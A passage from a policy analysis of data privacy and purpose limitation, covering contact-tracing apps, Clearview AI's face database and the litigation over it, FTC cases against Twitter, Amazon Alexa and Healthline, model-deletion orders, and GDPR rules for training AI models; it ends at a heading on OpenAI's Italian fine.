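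The government argued that the police should not have to ignore evidence that might help them catch a murderer. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any stored data, and ministers could have raised it before asking people to install the app. In the month after the disclosure, a few hundred users asked the government to remove their registration data, while many more people joined. These figures do not prove that the remaining users were content, because they expected to need the app to go shopping.

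Singapore wound the system down in February 2023. The health ministry said it had deleted the data, apart from records connected with the murder case.

A stricter law in advance would have helped, but Germany's experience suggests it might not have been enough. German law barred the police from using contact data that restaurants and bars collected during the pandemic, including through a check-in app called Luca. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who fell after leaving a bar. At their request, the local health office obtained the Luca records of other guests, and the police contacted 21 of them as possible witnesses. The prosecutors later apologised.

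### Apple and Google's contact-tracing system

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a system that would not give health authorities a list of contacts. Each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to generate codes that change every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones store these codes for 14 days. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, her phone uploads its keys, but not the codes it received from other phones. Every other phone downloads the keys, regenerates the codes from them, and checks whether it has stored any of those codes.

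TraceTogether also kept contacts on the phone at first. The main difference was that an infected Singaporean sent the health ministry her contacts' codes, which the ministry could turn into phone numbers. A health authority using Apple and Google's system received only random keys, so if the police had demanded its records, they could not have learned from those keys who had met whom.

In 2021 the research firm AppCensus found a privacy flaw in the system. Android phones were also writing the codes to system logs, which some preinstalled apps could read. Google said it was fixing the problem.

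Public health authorities got much less information under this design, so their staff could not call contacts, check that they were isolating or offer them help. They also could not see, for example, that ten infected people had attended the same wedding, or how many users had ignored a warning. Singapore's government said that TraceTogether and a separate check-in system had cut the time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

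Governments also had little choice in how their apps worked. Britain first built an app that sent contacts to a central database, but Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth while running in the background. In trials the app detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones, and the government switched to Apple and Google's system in June 2020. The companies also barred apps that used their system from collecting location data. This protected users from their governments, but it let two companies decide what elected governments could collect in a pandemic.

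The system still prevented many infections. Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021), in *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated that the new app in England and Wales sent about 1.7 million warnings in its first three months. By modelling how many of the people it warned were infected, they calculated that it had prevented about 284,000 cases. When they compared areas with higher and lower app use, they estimated about 594,000 prevented cases. The second estimate is less certain because people in areas with high app use may also be more careful in other ways.

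Researchers later recovered some of the missing knowledge without collecting names. The British app sent back anonymous reports of how close and how long risky contacts had been, and whether the user later reported a positive test. Contact tracers could not use these reports to work out whom to call, but Luca Ferretti and colleagues (2023) used them to study seven million contacts. They found that household contacts made up about 6 per cent of the total but 40 per cent of the transmissions.

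## Clearview AI and the ban on collecting faces

Google could give up its central location database because it had plenty of other business. Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, sells searches of a database of faces and would have little to sell without it. Since 2020, people in the United States have sued the company for collecting their faces without consent, and European regulators have ordered it to delete its data, but the database has kept growing.

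### From a photograph to a name

Clearview's software copies photographs from public websites, including social media and news sites, and saves a link to each photograph's source page. It then converts every face into a list of numbers describing the face's geometry, called a template or "faceprint". Developers train such software to give similar numbers to photographs of the same person and different numbers to photographs of different people. When a detective uploads a picture of an unknown man, the software makes a template of his face, compares it with the stored templates and returns the closest matches with their links.

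One link may lead to a profile with the man's name, and another to a picture of him at a church or a protest. Someone else may have posted these pictures, such as a friend sharing a wedding album. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Clearview kept photographs even after people had removed them from the web.

The company had about 3 billion images at the time. It now advertises more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. The company could not say how many people those images showed, as the headline of ID Tech Wire's *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database* indicates. IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022) reported that Clearview was adding 1.5 billion images a month and hoped to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable. The company did not reach 100 billion images within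 a year, as it had aimed to, but its database has more than tripled since March 2022.

### The Illinois consent rule

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, 2008) protects fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. A private company must tell people and get their written consent before it collects any of these. It may not sell them, and it needs consent or another reason listed in the act to disclose them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, even if they have lost no money.

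The Act does not cover photographs, so a company may copy a picture of a woman in Chicago without asking her. It needs her consent to make a face template from the picture, because the template lets a stranger look her up by her face. The Act therefore does not restrict newspapers and ordinary search engines.

The Act also exempts companies while they work for a state or local government agency. Clearview relied on this exemption to settle the first major case against it.

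### The 2022 settlement

In May 2020, the ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and others sued Clearview for making templates without consent. The *Settlement Agreement & Release*, which took effect in May 2022, bars Clearview from giving most private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database.

For five years, until May 2027, Clearview also may not serve police or other state and local agencies in Illinois, and it must filter photographs marked as coming from Illinois out of its search results. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block them from its results, but they must first send it a photograph of themselves.

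The agreement did not stop Clearview from collecting faces. The company promised to delete the templates it had made while it still served private customers, but it could make new ones from the same photographs. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" them. Clearview also could not delete the old templates yet, because it had to preserve them as evidence in other lawsuits.

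The government exemption explains much of this result. Once Clearview gave up its private customers, it could argue that the consent rule no longer applied to its collection. In practice, whether Clearview could legally make a template depended on who would search it, even though the rule was about collection.

The ACLU called the agreement a "big win" in *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, and Clearview called it a "huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU, declares a huge win*. The limit on customers protected people from uses like that of one billionaire, who before the lawsuit had used the app to find out who was having dinner with his daughter. But Clearview kept its database and its main market, the police.

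### A settlement paid in shares

Other people sued for damages in a class action that covered almost everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. A retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, and that a trial might bankrupt it. The two sides therefore agreed on a payment equal to a 23 per cent stake in the company.

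In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the Northern District of Illinois approved the settlement in March 2025 and valued the class's stake in Clearview at $51.75 million. The lawyers would take 39.1 per cent. The court expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the rest would average roughly $250 to $500 per person. Illinois residents would get ten times as much as people outside the four states whose laws offered the best claims. Nobody would be paid until someone bought the company or the stake, Clearview went public, or the class took a share of its revenue instead.

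Under the deal, Clearview's victims would earn more if the company became more successful. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also objected. One woman told the court she did not care if Clearview went bankrupt, because she wanted the "bad behavior" to stop.

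A federal appeals court overturned the settlement on 13 July 2026. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, ruled that nobody had separately represented people outside the four favoured states when the parties divided the money. He did not object in principle to a payment in shares, or to a settlement that let Clearview keep collecting. He reasoned that the Illinois law could not support a nationwide ban and that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial.

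The people who wanted compensation needed Clearview to survive, while those who wanted the collection to end had less reason to fear its bankruptcy. But if Clearview had gone bankrupt, creditors with a claim on its technology might have sold that technology to another company. The case has returned to the trial court, so Clearview may still have to keep the old templates as evidence.

### Orders and fines in Europe

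The European Union's data protection law has no general exception for public photographs. It treats templates used to identify people as sensitive data, which companies may process only with explicit consent or on another narrow ground. Regulators in seven European countries have ruled against Clearview.

| Country | Order | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg), 2021 | Delete one man's template | None |
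| Italy, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy | €20 million |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents | £7.5 million |
| Greece, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | €20 million |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Austria, 2023 | Delete one complainant's data | None |
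| Netherlands, 2024 | Stop the violations | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

Regulators in the EU have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but none appears to have collected the money or confirmed that the company deleted the faces of its country's residents. France imposed its second fine because the company had sent no proof that it had obeyed the first decision. Techdirt's *Clearview Clears 30 Billion Scraped Images* noted in 2023 that the company still owed millions. In June 2026 the Czech journalist Julie Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, judged that Europe's enforcement of its law against Clearview was going badly.

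Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. Regulators have had more success with organisations against which they can enforce the law. Sweden's regulator, for instance, fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview. European rules against collecting faces have therefore also mainly limited who can search them.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited the use of AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the web. Clearview's method fits this description almost exactly, but regulators still have to enforce the ban against an American company. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who can ignore a fine while in New York more easily than the risk of arrest when they travel to Europe.

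### The British case

Clearview challenged the British order in court. The regulator had told it to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data and to delete what it held, as Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains. Because Clearview had no UK office or customers, British data protection law could apply to it only if its work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

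A detective in Ohio might search for a face on Clearview and get back a photograph of a man at a march in Manchester. In 2023 a tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring by its customers, but ruled for the company because those customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the scope of the law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal held that serving foreign governments does not exempt a private company. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

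Clearview appealed first, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argued that it does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that only governments can claim the legal protection given to governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If the judges decide that Clearview itself monitors people, the nationality of its customers will not matter.

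The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the regulator wins, it must still defend the order before the lower tribunal and then find a way to enforce it in the United States.

### Public photographs and free speech

Clearview's main defence is that it collects only what anyone can already see. Search engines also copy public pages, and a detective may look through them by hand. Hamilton noted that the plaintiffs did not accuse Clearview of hacking or of tricking anyone into giving it photographs. Developers who copy the web to train language models make a similar argument.

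In the ACLU case, Clearview also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its work, because analysing public photographs and telling a customer what they show is a form of speech. According to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, the plaintiffs replied that the Illinois law does not directly regulate speech and would be justified even if it burdened speech to some extent. A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, but the parties settled before a trial could test these arguments.

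The comparison with a search engine works better for the photographs than for the templates. A woman in the background of a stranger's holiday picture used to be practically anonymous, because nobody could find the picture by searching for her face. Once Clearview makes a template of her face, someone who photographs her in the street could find that picture, along with everything else the web shows about her. She also can't change her face as she could a leaked password. In Nissenbaum's terms, the photograph has moved into a flow of information with very different norms.

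However, a rule against copying anything public would go too far. In 2025 a judge in the Canadian province of Alberta upheld its power to regulate Clearview, but found the province's consent rule for material on the internet so broad that it violated freedom of expression. The rule would also have applied to ordinary search engines. The Illinois law largely avoids this problem because it doesn't cover photographs.

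Clearview has also sought data from outside the public web. 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots* describes a deal that collapsed in a dispute over whether the data were useful.

### Crimes solved and people misidentified

The company's other defence is that its searches solve crimes. Investigators have used them to identify victims in old child-abuse cases. In Florida, a search helped a man charged with vehicular homicide find the passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges. A database of mugshots would probably not have included that witness. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reported that Ukraine had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers.

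Nobody has published a reliable count of the crimes Clearview has helped solve. Police had run 2 million searches by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, but that figure doesn't include their results. Some matches are wrong. After a Clearview search misidentified Randal Quran Reid, police in Georgia arrested him in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail.

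Government use has spread beyond such investigations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Court records disclosed in 2026 show that ICE investigators used Clearview in undercover surveillance connected with protests. The 2022 settlement does not prevent this, because it limits who may search the database but lets government agencies decide what to use it for.

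Clearview's searches may also soon reveal more. In September 2026, Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* described a tool Clearview was testing that uses a face to find a person's possible addresses, employers and associates.

### Deterring Facebook and deterring Clearview

The Illinois law worked better against companies with other products. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over software that recognised people in users' photographs, and in 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces.

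Facebook's payment was less than 1 per cent of its market value, whereas the class settlement would have cost Clearview 23 per cent. But Clearview, unlike Facebook, could not drop face recognition and carry on. Larger damages would not necessarily have helped. If Clearview held templates of a million Illinois residents, $1,000 for each would come to $1 billion, more than four times what the company was worth. It could not have paid that, so raising the sum further would hardly have changed its incentives.

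Copying images takes few resources. Clearview, a small start-up, gathered 3 billion of them in about three years, before most regulators had heard of it. It had no European office for regulators to inspect or bank account for them to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

Deletion is hard to check even when a company agrees to it. Clearview does not know the names of the people in its database, and its co-founder Hoan Ton-That argued that nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is French. The Illinois filter shows that the company can remove some pictures by location, but many have no location data, and others may have been taken while the person was away from home.

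A regulator could ask French volunteers to submit their photographs and see whether Clearview finds them. If Clearview found nothing, the regulator still could not tell whether the company had deleted the volunteers' templates or only hidden them from the results. Inspectors would need access to the company's servers to find out, and they would have to return regularly, because Clearview could copy the same photographs from the web again the next day.

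## US penalties for reusing data: Twitter, Alexa and Healthline

Unlike Clearview, which collected face images of people it had never dealt with, Twitter, Amazon and the health website Healthline got their data from their own users. Regulators penalised the three companies for what they later did with it.

The United States has no general federal law that limits companies to using data for the purpose they collected it for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, so a company that gets into trouble for reusing data has usually told users it would do something different. Federal law on children's data and California's privacy law are stricter.

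### Twitter's security phone numbers

From May 2013, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), about 2 million people gave a number for two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password. Another 37 million gave a number or address in case they lost their passwords. About 104 million did so because Twitter asked them to prove who they were, for example after it noticed suspicious activity, and they had little choice if they wanted to regain full access to their accounts.

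Twitter also fed the numbers and addresses into its advertising system. A shoe shop, for example, could upload a list of its customers' phone numbers, and Twitter would find the accounts with the same numbers and show those users the shop's advertisements. Advertisers could also upload lists from data brokers.

Twitter itself disclosed in October 2019 that it had used phone numbers collected for account security to target ads. *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads* (DW, 2019) reports that the company called this an error and said it had stopped on 17 September. By then it had been asking users for the numbers for more than six years without mentioning advertising. *Twitter says it used security phone numbers for ad targeting* (Wagner, 2019) reports that Facebook had done much the same, and that the FTC had ordered it to stop that July as part of a $5 billion settlement. That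 order may have prompted Twitter to check its own systems.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Twitter could be fined because it was already under a 2011 order, issued after hackers broke in twice, that forbade it to mislead users about how it protected their contact details. It paid $150 million in 2022, which was about a dollar for each affected user and about 5 per cent of its advertising revenue for 2019.

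The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) bars Twitter from using for advertising the phone numbers it already had. It also requires Twitter to let people secure their accounts without a phone number, such as with an authentication app. This limits what Twitter collects, because users who choose the app don't have to give Twitter a number and trust it with how the number is used.

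The ban on using phone numbers for advertising covers only those Twitter obtained before the order. The company must not mislead people about numbers it collects later, but it could apparently use them for advertising if it said so clearly when asking for them.

Twitter's privacy policy mentioned advertising, but the security prompts did not. In a private lawsuit over the same conduct, a California appeals court ruled in January 2026 that users had agreed to the practice by accepting the policy. The state's Supreme Court has since agreed to review the case, though the company says the review concerns only who may sue. The FTC had looked at what users saw when they typed in their phone numbers. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so the prompts are a better guide to what users thought they were agreeing to.

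X Corp., which took over Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, has asked the FTC to lift the order. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026), X Corp. blames the reuse on engineers who failed to keep the security data separate. It argues that everyone responsible has left, that an outside assessor found no material violations of the order, and that compliance has cost it nearly $17 million and diverts engineers from work on AI. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that lifting the order would let a company escape its privacy obligations by changing its name. The FTC (2026) asked for public comment in June and had apparently not decided by early December.

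Twitter's change of ownership is also a reason to keep the order. Users gave their phone numbers to Twitter under its old management, and the new management may feel less bound by a promise it did not make.

### The transcripts Amazon kept

Amazon told users of Alexa, its voice assistant, that they could delete their recordings at any time. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 Amazon deleted the audio but kept a written transcript, which it could still use to improve its products. When a user pressed "delete recording", the transcript disappeared from the screen along with the play button, so both the audio and the transcript appeared to have been deleted.

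More than 800,000 children under 13 had Alexa profiles. Children pronounce words differently from adults, so their recordings were especially useful for training Alexa to understand children. By default, Amazon kept these recordings for ever. Federal law allows a company to keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. The government argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and did not need to keep it for ever to improve the software.

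Amazon had similar trouble deleting the locations of people who used Alexa's phone app. In February 2018 it discovered that copies remained in secondary stores that users' deletion requests did not reach. Amazon employees regularly used the data in these stores to improve Alexa. The company marked the problem as fixed that October, learned in April 2019 that it was not, and took action in September 2019. It then found more deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022.

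This record suggests that Amazon was at least sometimes trying to keep its promise. It had lost track of its copies, much as the NSA had lost track of the programs that could search its phone records. Amazon's internal limits on access did not work well either. For about a year, 30,000 employees could access users' voice recordings, though roughly half had no business need to.

Users could not have learned any of this from their own screens. The technology site CNET reported in May 2019 that Amazon kept the transcripts, and the FTC sent the company its first formal demand for information that July. Two months later, Amazon began letting users set their recordings to delete automatically after three or eighteen months.

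Amazon settled in 2023 for $25 million without admitting the allegations. That was about 35 minutes of revenue, based on the annual figure in the complaint. Amazon also had to delete the data of any child whose profile had been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep the profile.

When the FTC announced the settlement, its head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, said that the law did not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". But the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bans training on the data only after Amazon has processed its deletion. It expressly allows the company to keep using models it built earlier, so Amazon could keep the improvements it had made with the recordings it had to delete.

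### Healthline's article titles

Healthline publishes medical articles and earns money from advertising. When someone opened an article, software on the page sent the article's title and an identifier for the reader to advertising companies. One title was "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know." An advertising company could add the title to its profile of the reader and infer that they had HIV, though they might have been reading for a friend.

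California's privacy law, like the EU's, includes purpose limitation. In a 2026 release, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the permitted purposes as those "consistent with the reasonable expectations of consumers" (California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft*). His office first enforced this principle in the Healthline case of July 2025.

Lawyers read Healthline's privacy policy differently. Hogan Lovells' *CCPA compliance in the health sector* said the policy's general descriptions arguably covered the sharing, while Greenberg Traurig's *California CCPA Settlement* stressed that Healthline had never mentioned article titles. The attorney general's argument works on either reading, because readers would not expect a broad sentence about advertising to cover a possible diagnosis. Under this approach, a company can't escape purpose limitation simply by writing a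 vaguer policy. Twitter's successor has tried in court to use Twitter's old policy to escape it.

Healthline also let readers opt out of targeted advertising, but the setting did not work properly, and more than a dozen outside companies still received data about people who had used it. After the attorney general contacted Healthline, it blamed a contractor that may have failed to block all the trackers, according to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com*. How long the sharing had gone on is less clear than in the Twitter and Alexa cases.

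Healthline paid $1.55 million and agreed to stop sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis. It must also check its contracts with advertising partners and review its privacy practices every year for three years. Someone still has to decide which titles suggest a diagnosis, and the attorney general treated articles of general interest differently. But a person who reads six general articles about multiple sclerosis in one evening may reveal as much as someone who opens a guide for new patients.

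### Driving records sold to insurers' suppliers

Later cases have concerned cars. General Motors offered drivers a feature called Smart Driver, which was supposed to help them assess their driving. The FTC alleged that the company recorded some cars' locations as often as every three seconds and sold data on hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, whose customers included insurers. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bars General Motors from giving such data to these agencies for five years. The company paid no fine because it had not breached an earlier order.

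Drivers learned of the practice partly through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2024 The New York Times described a man whose insurance had risen by 21 per cent. He asked the data company LexisNexis for his file, as the Act allows, and received a record of 640 trips he and his wife had taken in their Chevrolet. Most people whose data is reused have no similar right to see where it went.

In May 2026 California announced a proposed $12.75 million settlement with a provider of connected-vehicle services over how it collected, kept, used and disclosed vehicle data. Pillsbury's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026) describes it as the state's first public case about data minimisation. California has begun to enforce limits on collection and retention as well as reuse.

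### Orders to delete models

A company that deletes wrongly used data can still profit from a model it trained on that data. The FTC tried to prevent this in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. But it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also used some of the pictures to train face-recognition software for business customers, and kept pictures from closed accounts.

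The FTC did not fine Everalbum, but required it to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, the face templates it had made without users' express consent, and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the deletion requirement because the agency had previously let companies keep algorithms that derived much of their value from wrongly obtained data.

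The FTC issued similar orders against the company behind Weight Watchers in 2022, over an app that had collected children's data without proper consent, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, it also announced a stricter one with Ring, Amazon's camera company, which had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. Perhaps it was harder to ask Amazon to scrap speech software that millions of households relied on, when the disputed recordings were only part of the training data.

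Everalbum had to send the FTC a sworn statement confirming that it had obeyed. Lying in such a statement is a crime, which deters most companies, but the regulator still doesn't see the deletion happen. An employee can copy a model in minutes. A company can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which passes on some of what the old one learned without using the original pictures.

Regulators might instead test a suspect model. A model often predicts examples from its training set slightly better than similar examples that were not in that set, so a tester can compare the two. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tried such tests on large language models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, but most did barely better than guessing. One reason is that these models are trained on enormous amounts of text and usually process each passage only once or a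 few times.

An inspector also cannot settle whether a disputed record was used by examining the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can reach practically the same weights with different training data. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and another batch without the disputed record may give almost the same adjustment. A company could therefore produce a plausible training log that leaves the record out. An inspector would have to supervise the training or have records of it that the company could not alter.

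Developers can truly delete data from a model with less retraining if they plan for it. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With ten parts, removing one person's photographs means retraining one model on a tenth of the data instead of all of it. But each model learns from less data, so the combined system may be less accurate. The method also doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

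### The Facebook engineers' memo

X Corp. said Twitter's systems had failed to keep security data separate from advertising data. In a 2021 memo, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division warned their managers of the same problem on a larger scale. The news site Motherboard published the memo in April 2022.

The engineers wrote that Facebook did not have adequate control over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently make the promises regulators expected, such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They explained that the company had for years let its teams draw freely on shared stores of data. They compared users' data to ink that someone pours into a lake and then has to put back in the bottle.

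Facebook replied that the memo did not describe its many privacy controls and did not show that it was breaking the law. The engineers who wrote it were asking for money and staff, which gave them a reason to stress how bad things were. But their account fits what two Facebook engineers told a court-appointed expert in a lawsuit over the company's data sharing. In a transcript The Intercept published in 2022, one of them doubted that any single person could say where Facebook stored all of a user's data.

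In its 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed not to use phone numbers collected for security for advertising. Two years later, the engineers who wrote the memo doubted that the company could reliably keep promises of this type, though they did not write that it had broken this one. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the settlement in other ways and proposed stricter limits. Meta has argued that only a federal court can oversee the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

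### Labels that follow the data

*How Meta Enforces Purpose Limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at Scale* (2024) describes a technical way to restrict data to permitted purposes. Meta had previously written checks into individual programs or stored restricted data separately, but both methods became hard to maintain as data passed through more systems. Its newer software, Policy Zones, labels data with its permitted purposes and keeps the label attached when a program copies or transforms the data.

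Suppose a column of phone numbers has the label "security only". A program that sends login codes has the same label, so it may read the column. An engineer on the advertising team writes a program to copy the numbers into a table for matching customers. Once the program reads the column, Policy Zones treats whatever it produces as "security only" too. The advertising table does not have that label, so the software blocks the copy. If the engineer copies the numbers into a new table first, that table must also have the label, and the software blocks any copy from there to the advertising table.

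A system like this could have prevented Twitter's mistake if someone had labelled the phone numbers correctly. It resembles the tags that the US president's science advisers proposed in 2014, and it does more than the NSA's search rule did because it also tracks the results. It works best against honest mistakes, since the company that writes the labels can also change them.

Before switching on blocking, Meta's engineers run the software in a mode that only records violations, because blocking them right away might stop programs that people rely on. The engineers then have to review the flows it finds and either label the destination, stop the flow or certify that no restricted data pass through it. If they certify a flow wrongly, the software will not detect the restricted data in it. Policy Zones also can't track data that leave Meta's systems, for example when an employee reads a phone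 number aloud or an advertiser downloads a report.

Limiting learned weights to one purpose is harder still. Suppose Meta trains a model to detect stolen accounts using phone numbers users gave for security, and the advertising team wants to use the same model to guess which users live together. The software can record that the model was trained on the numbers and label the whole model "security only". But it cannot separate the weights that depend on phone numbers from the rest, because training adjusts the same weights in response to millions of different records.

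The company then has to treat the entire model as restricted or accept that some of the data's value will reach the advertising team. If it combines data with many different labels in one large model, restricting the whole model may leave almost no permitted uses. It is much easier to check the labels before training and leave out the restricted numbers, and doing so amounts to an acquisition rule for the model.

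## Training AI models on personal data in the European Union

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis to collect personal data for training, and purpose limitation restricts what it may do with the data later. Regulators have used the GDPR to change how OpenAI, X and Meta train their models, mostly by making them inform people and accept objections. A court overturned the only fine over the launch of ChatGPT.

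### A legal basis for collection

The GDPR recognises six legal bases for processing personal data. One is consent, which suits a company that pays volunteers to record their voices. A developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them, so it usually relies on "legitimate interest" instead. To do so, it must have a lawful and specific interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and avoid a disproportionate effect on the people concerned. *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, says that offering a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, even for profit. But a developer does not need personal data if anonymised data would suffice.

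The effect on people depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, and the CNIL derives several limits on scraping (copying websites automatically) from this. A developer should decide in advance which kinds of data it needs and delete irrelevant data at once. It should also avoid sites that disallow scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that scrapers should not copy. Depending on the risk, it may have to exclude health forums, collect only pages that anyone can read without an account, and let people object before scraping starts.

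A company can collect data without consent and still face a fairly strict rule on what it collects. But a website's owner writes its robots.txt file, so a patient who describes her illness on a forum depends on the forum's owner to refuse collection on her behalf.

Information about health, religion, politics and sexuality has the same stronger protection as the face templates in Clearview's database. Exceptions to this protection include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves. A scraper will pick up some protected information however carefully its developers choose the sites, and a friend's post about someone's cancer fits neither exception.

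### Old posts and a new model

Purpose limitation matters most when a company wants to use data it already has for a new purpose. If the company did not tell people about that purpose when it collected their data, and has neither their consent nor a law that permits the reuse, it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR lists five factors to consider in this test.

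Suppose a nurse in Lyon wrote a public Facebook post in 2011 about her divorce, and Meta now wants to train a general language model on it. Meta must consider how this use relates to the purposes for which Facebook collected the post, which were to show it to other people and to sell advertising beside it. A model that removes abusive posts from Facebook would have some connection with those purposes, but one that writes legal letters and computer code for people who have never used Facebook has very little.

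The context of the original collection also matters. The nurse made her post public, so she accepted that strangers might read it. But in 2011 she could hardly have expected a company to use it to teach software to write. The CNIL notes that people may know others can reuse some of what they post, but may not expect this in every situation or for every kind of public data.

The content of the posts makes Meta's position worse. The woman's post is about her marriage and describes her former husband, who did not write it. Her other posts may be about illness or children. Software can remove many such posts before training, but it will miss some.

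The consequences for the nurse are probably small. Training on her post changes the model's weights very slightly, and most users will never learn anything about her. But the model might repeat her words, or mention the divorce when a future employer asks about her.

Finally, Meta can add safeguards. It can remove names, delete duplicate texts, filter the model's answers, and give people time to object before training begins.

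The law does not assign weights to these factors. In this example, the purpose, the context and often the type of data count against Meta, while the consequences and safeguards depend largely on how well its engineers work. A company with strong safeguards could make a plausible case for using ordinary public posts, but would struggle to make one for private messages.

A rival that scrapes the same Facebook post does not have to pass this compatibility test, because it has no earlier purpose. It needs only a legal basis for collecting the post. If Facebook sold the rival its users' posts, however, Facebook would have to show that the sale was compatible with its original purpose for collecting them.

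### A purpose for a general model

All of this assumes that the developer can state the new purpose. A railway company that trains software to count passengers knows it needs pictures of its trains and platforms, and it can judge when it has enough. The developer of a general model doesn't know how its customers will use it.

The CNIL requires developers to state the type of model and list its foreseeable functions. It also recommends that they name the riskiest capabilities, any functions the design excludes, and the terms on which others may use the model. Each business that uses the model must define a purpose for its own use.

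Listing the tasks a model will perform does little to limit what its developer collects, because almost any text may help a model that has to answer questions, translate, summarise and write letters. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepts very large training sets, provided the developer considers beforehand which personal data are useful and sets up its software to collect only those.

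A stated list of functions helps limit later changes of purpose. A developer that has promised a model for translating and summarising will find it harder to justify using the same texts to identify anonymous writers by their style.

### OpenAI's fine in Italy

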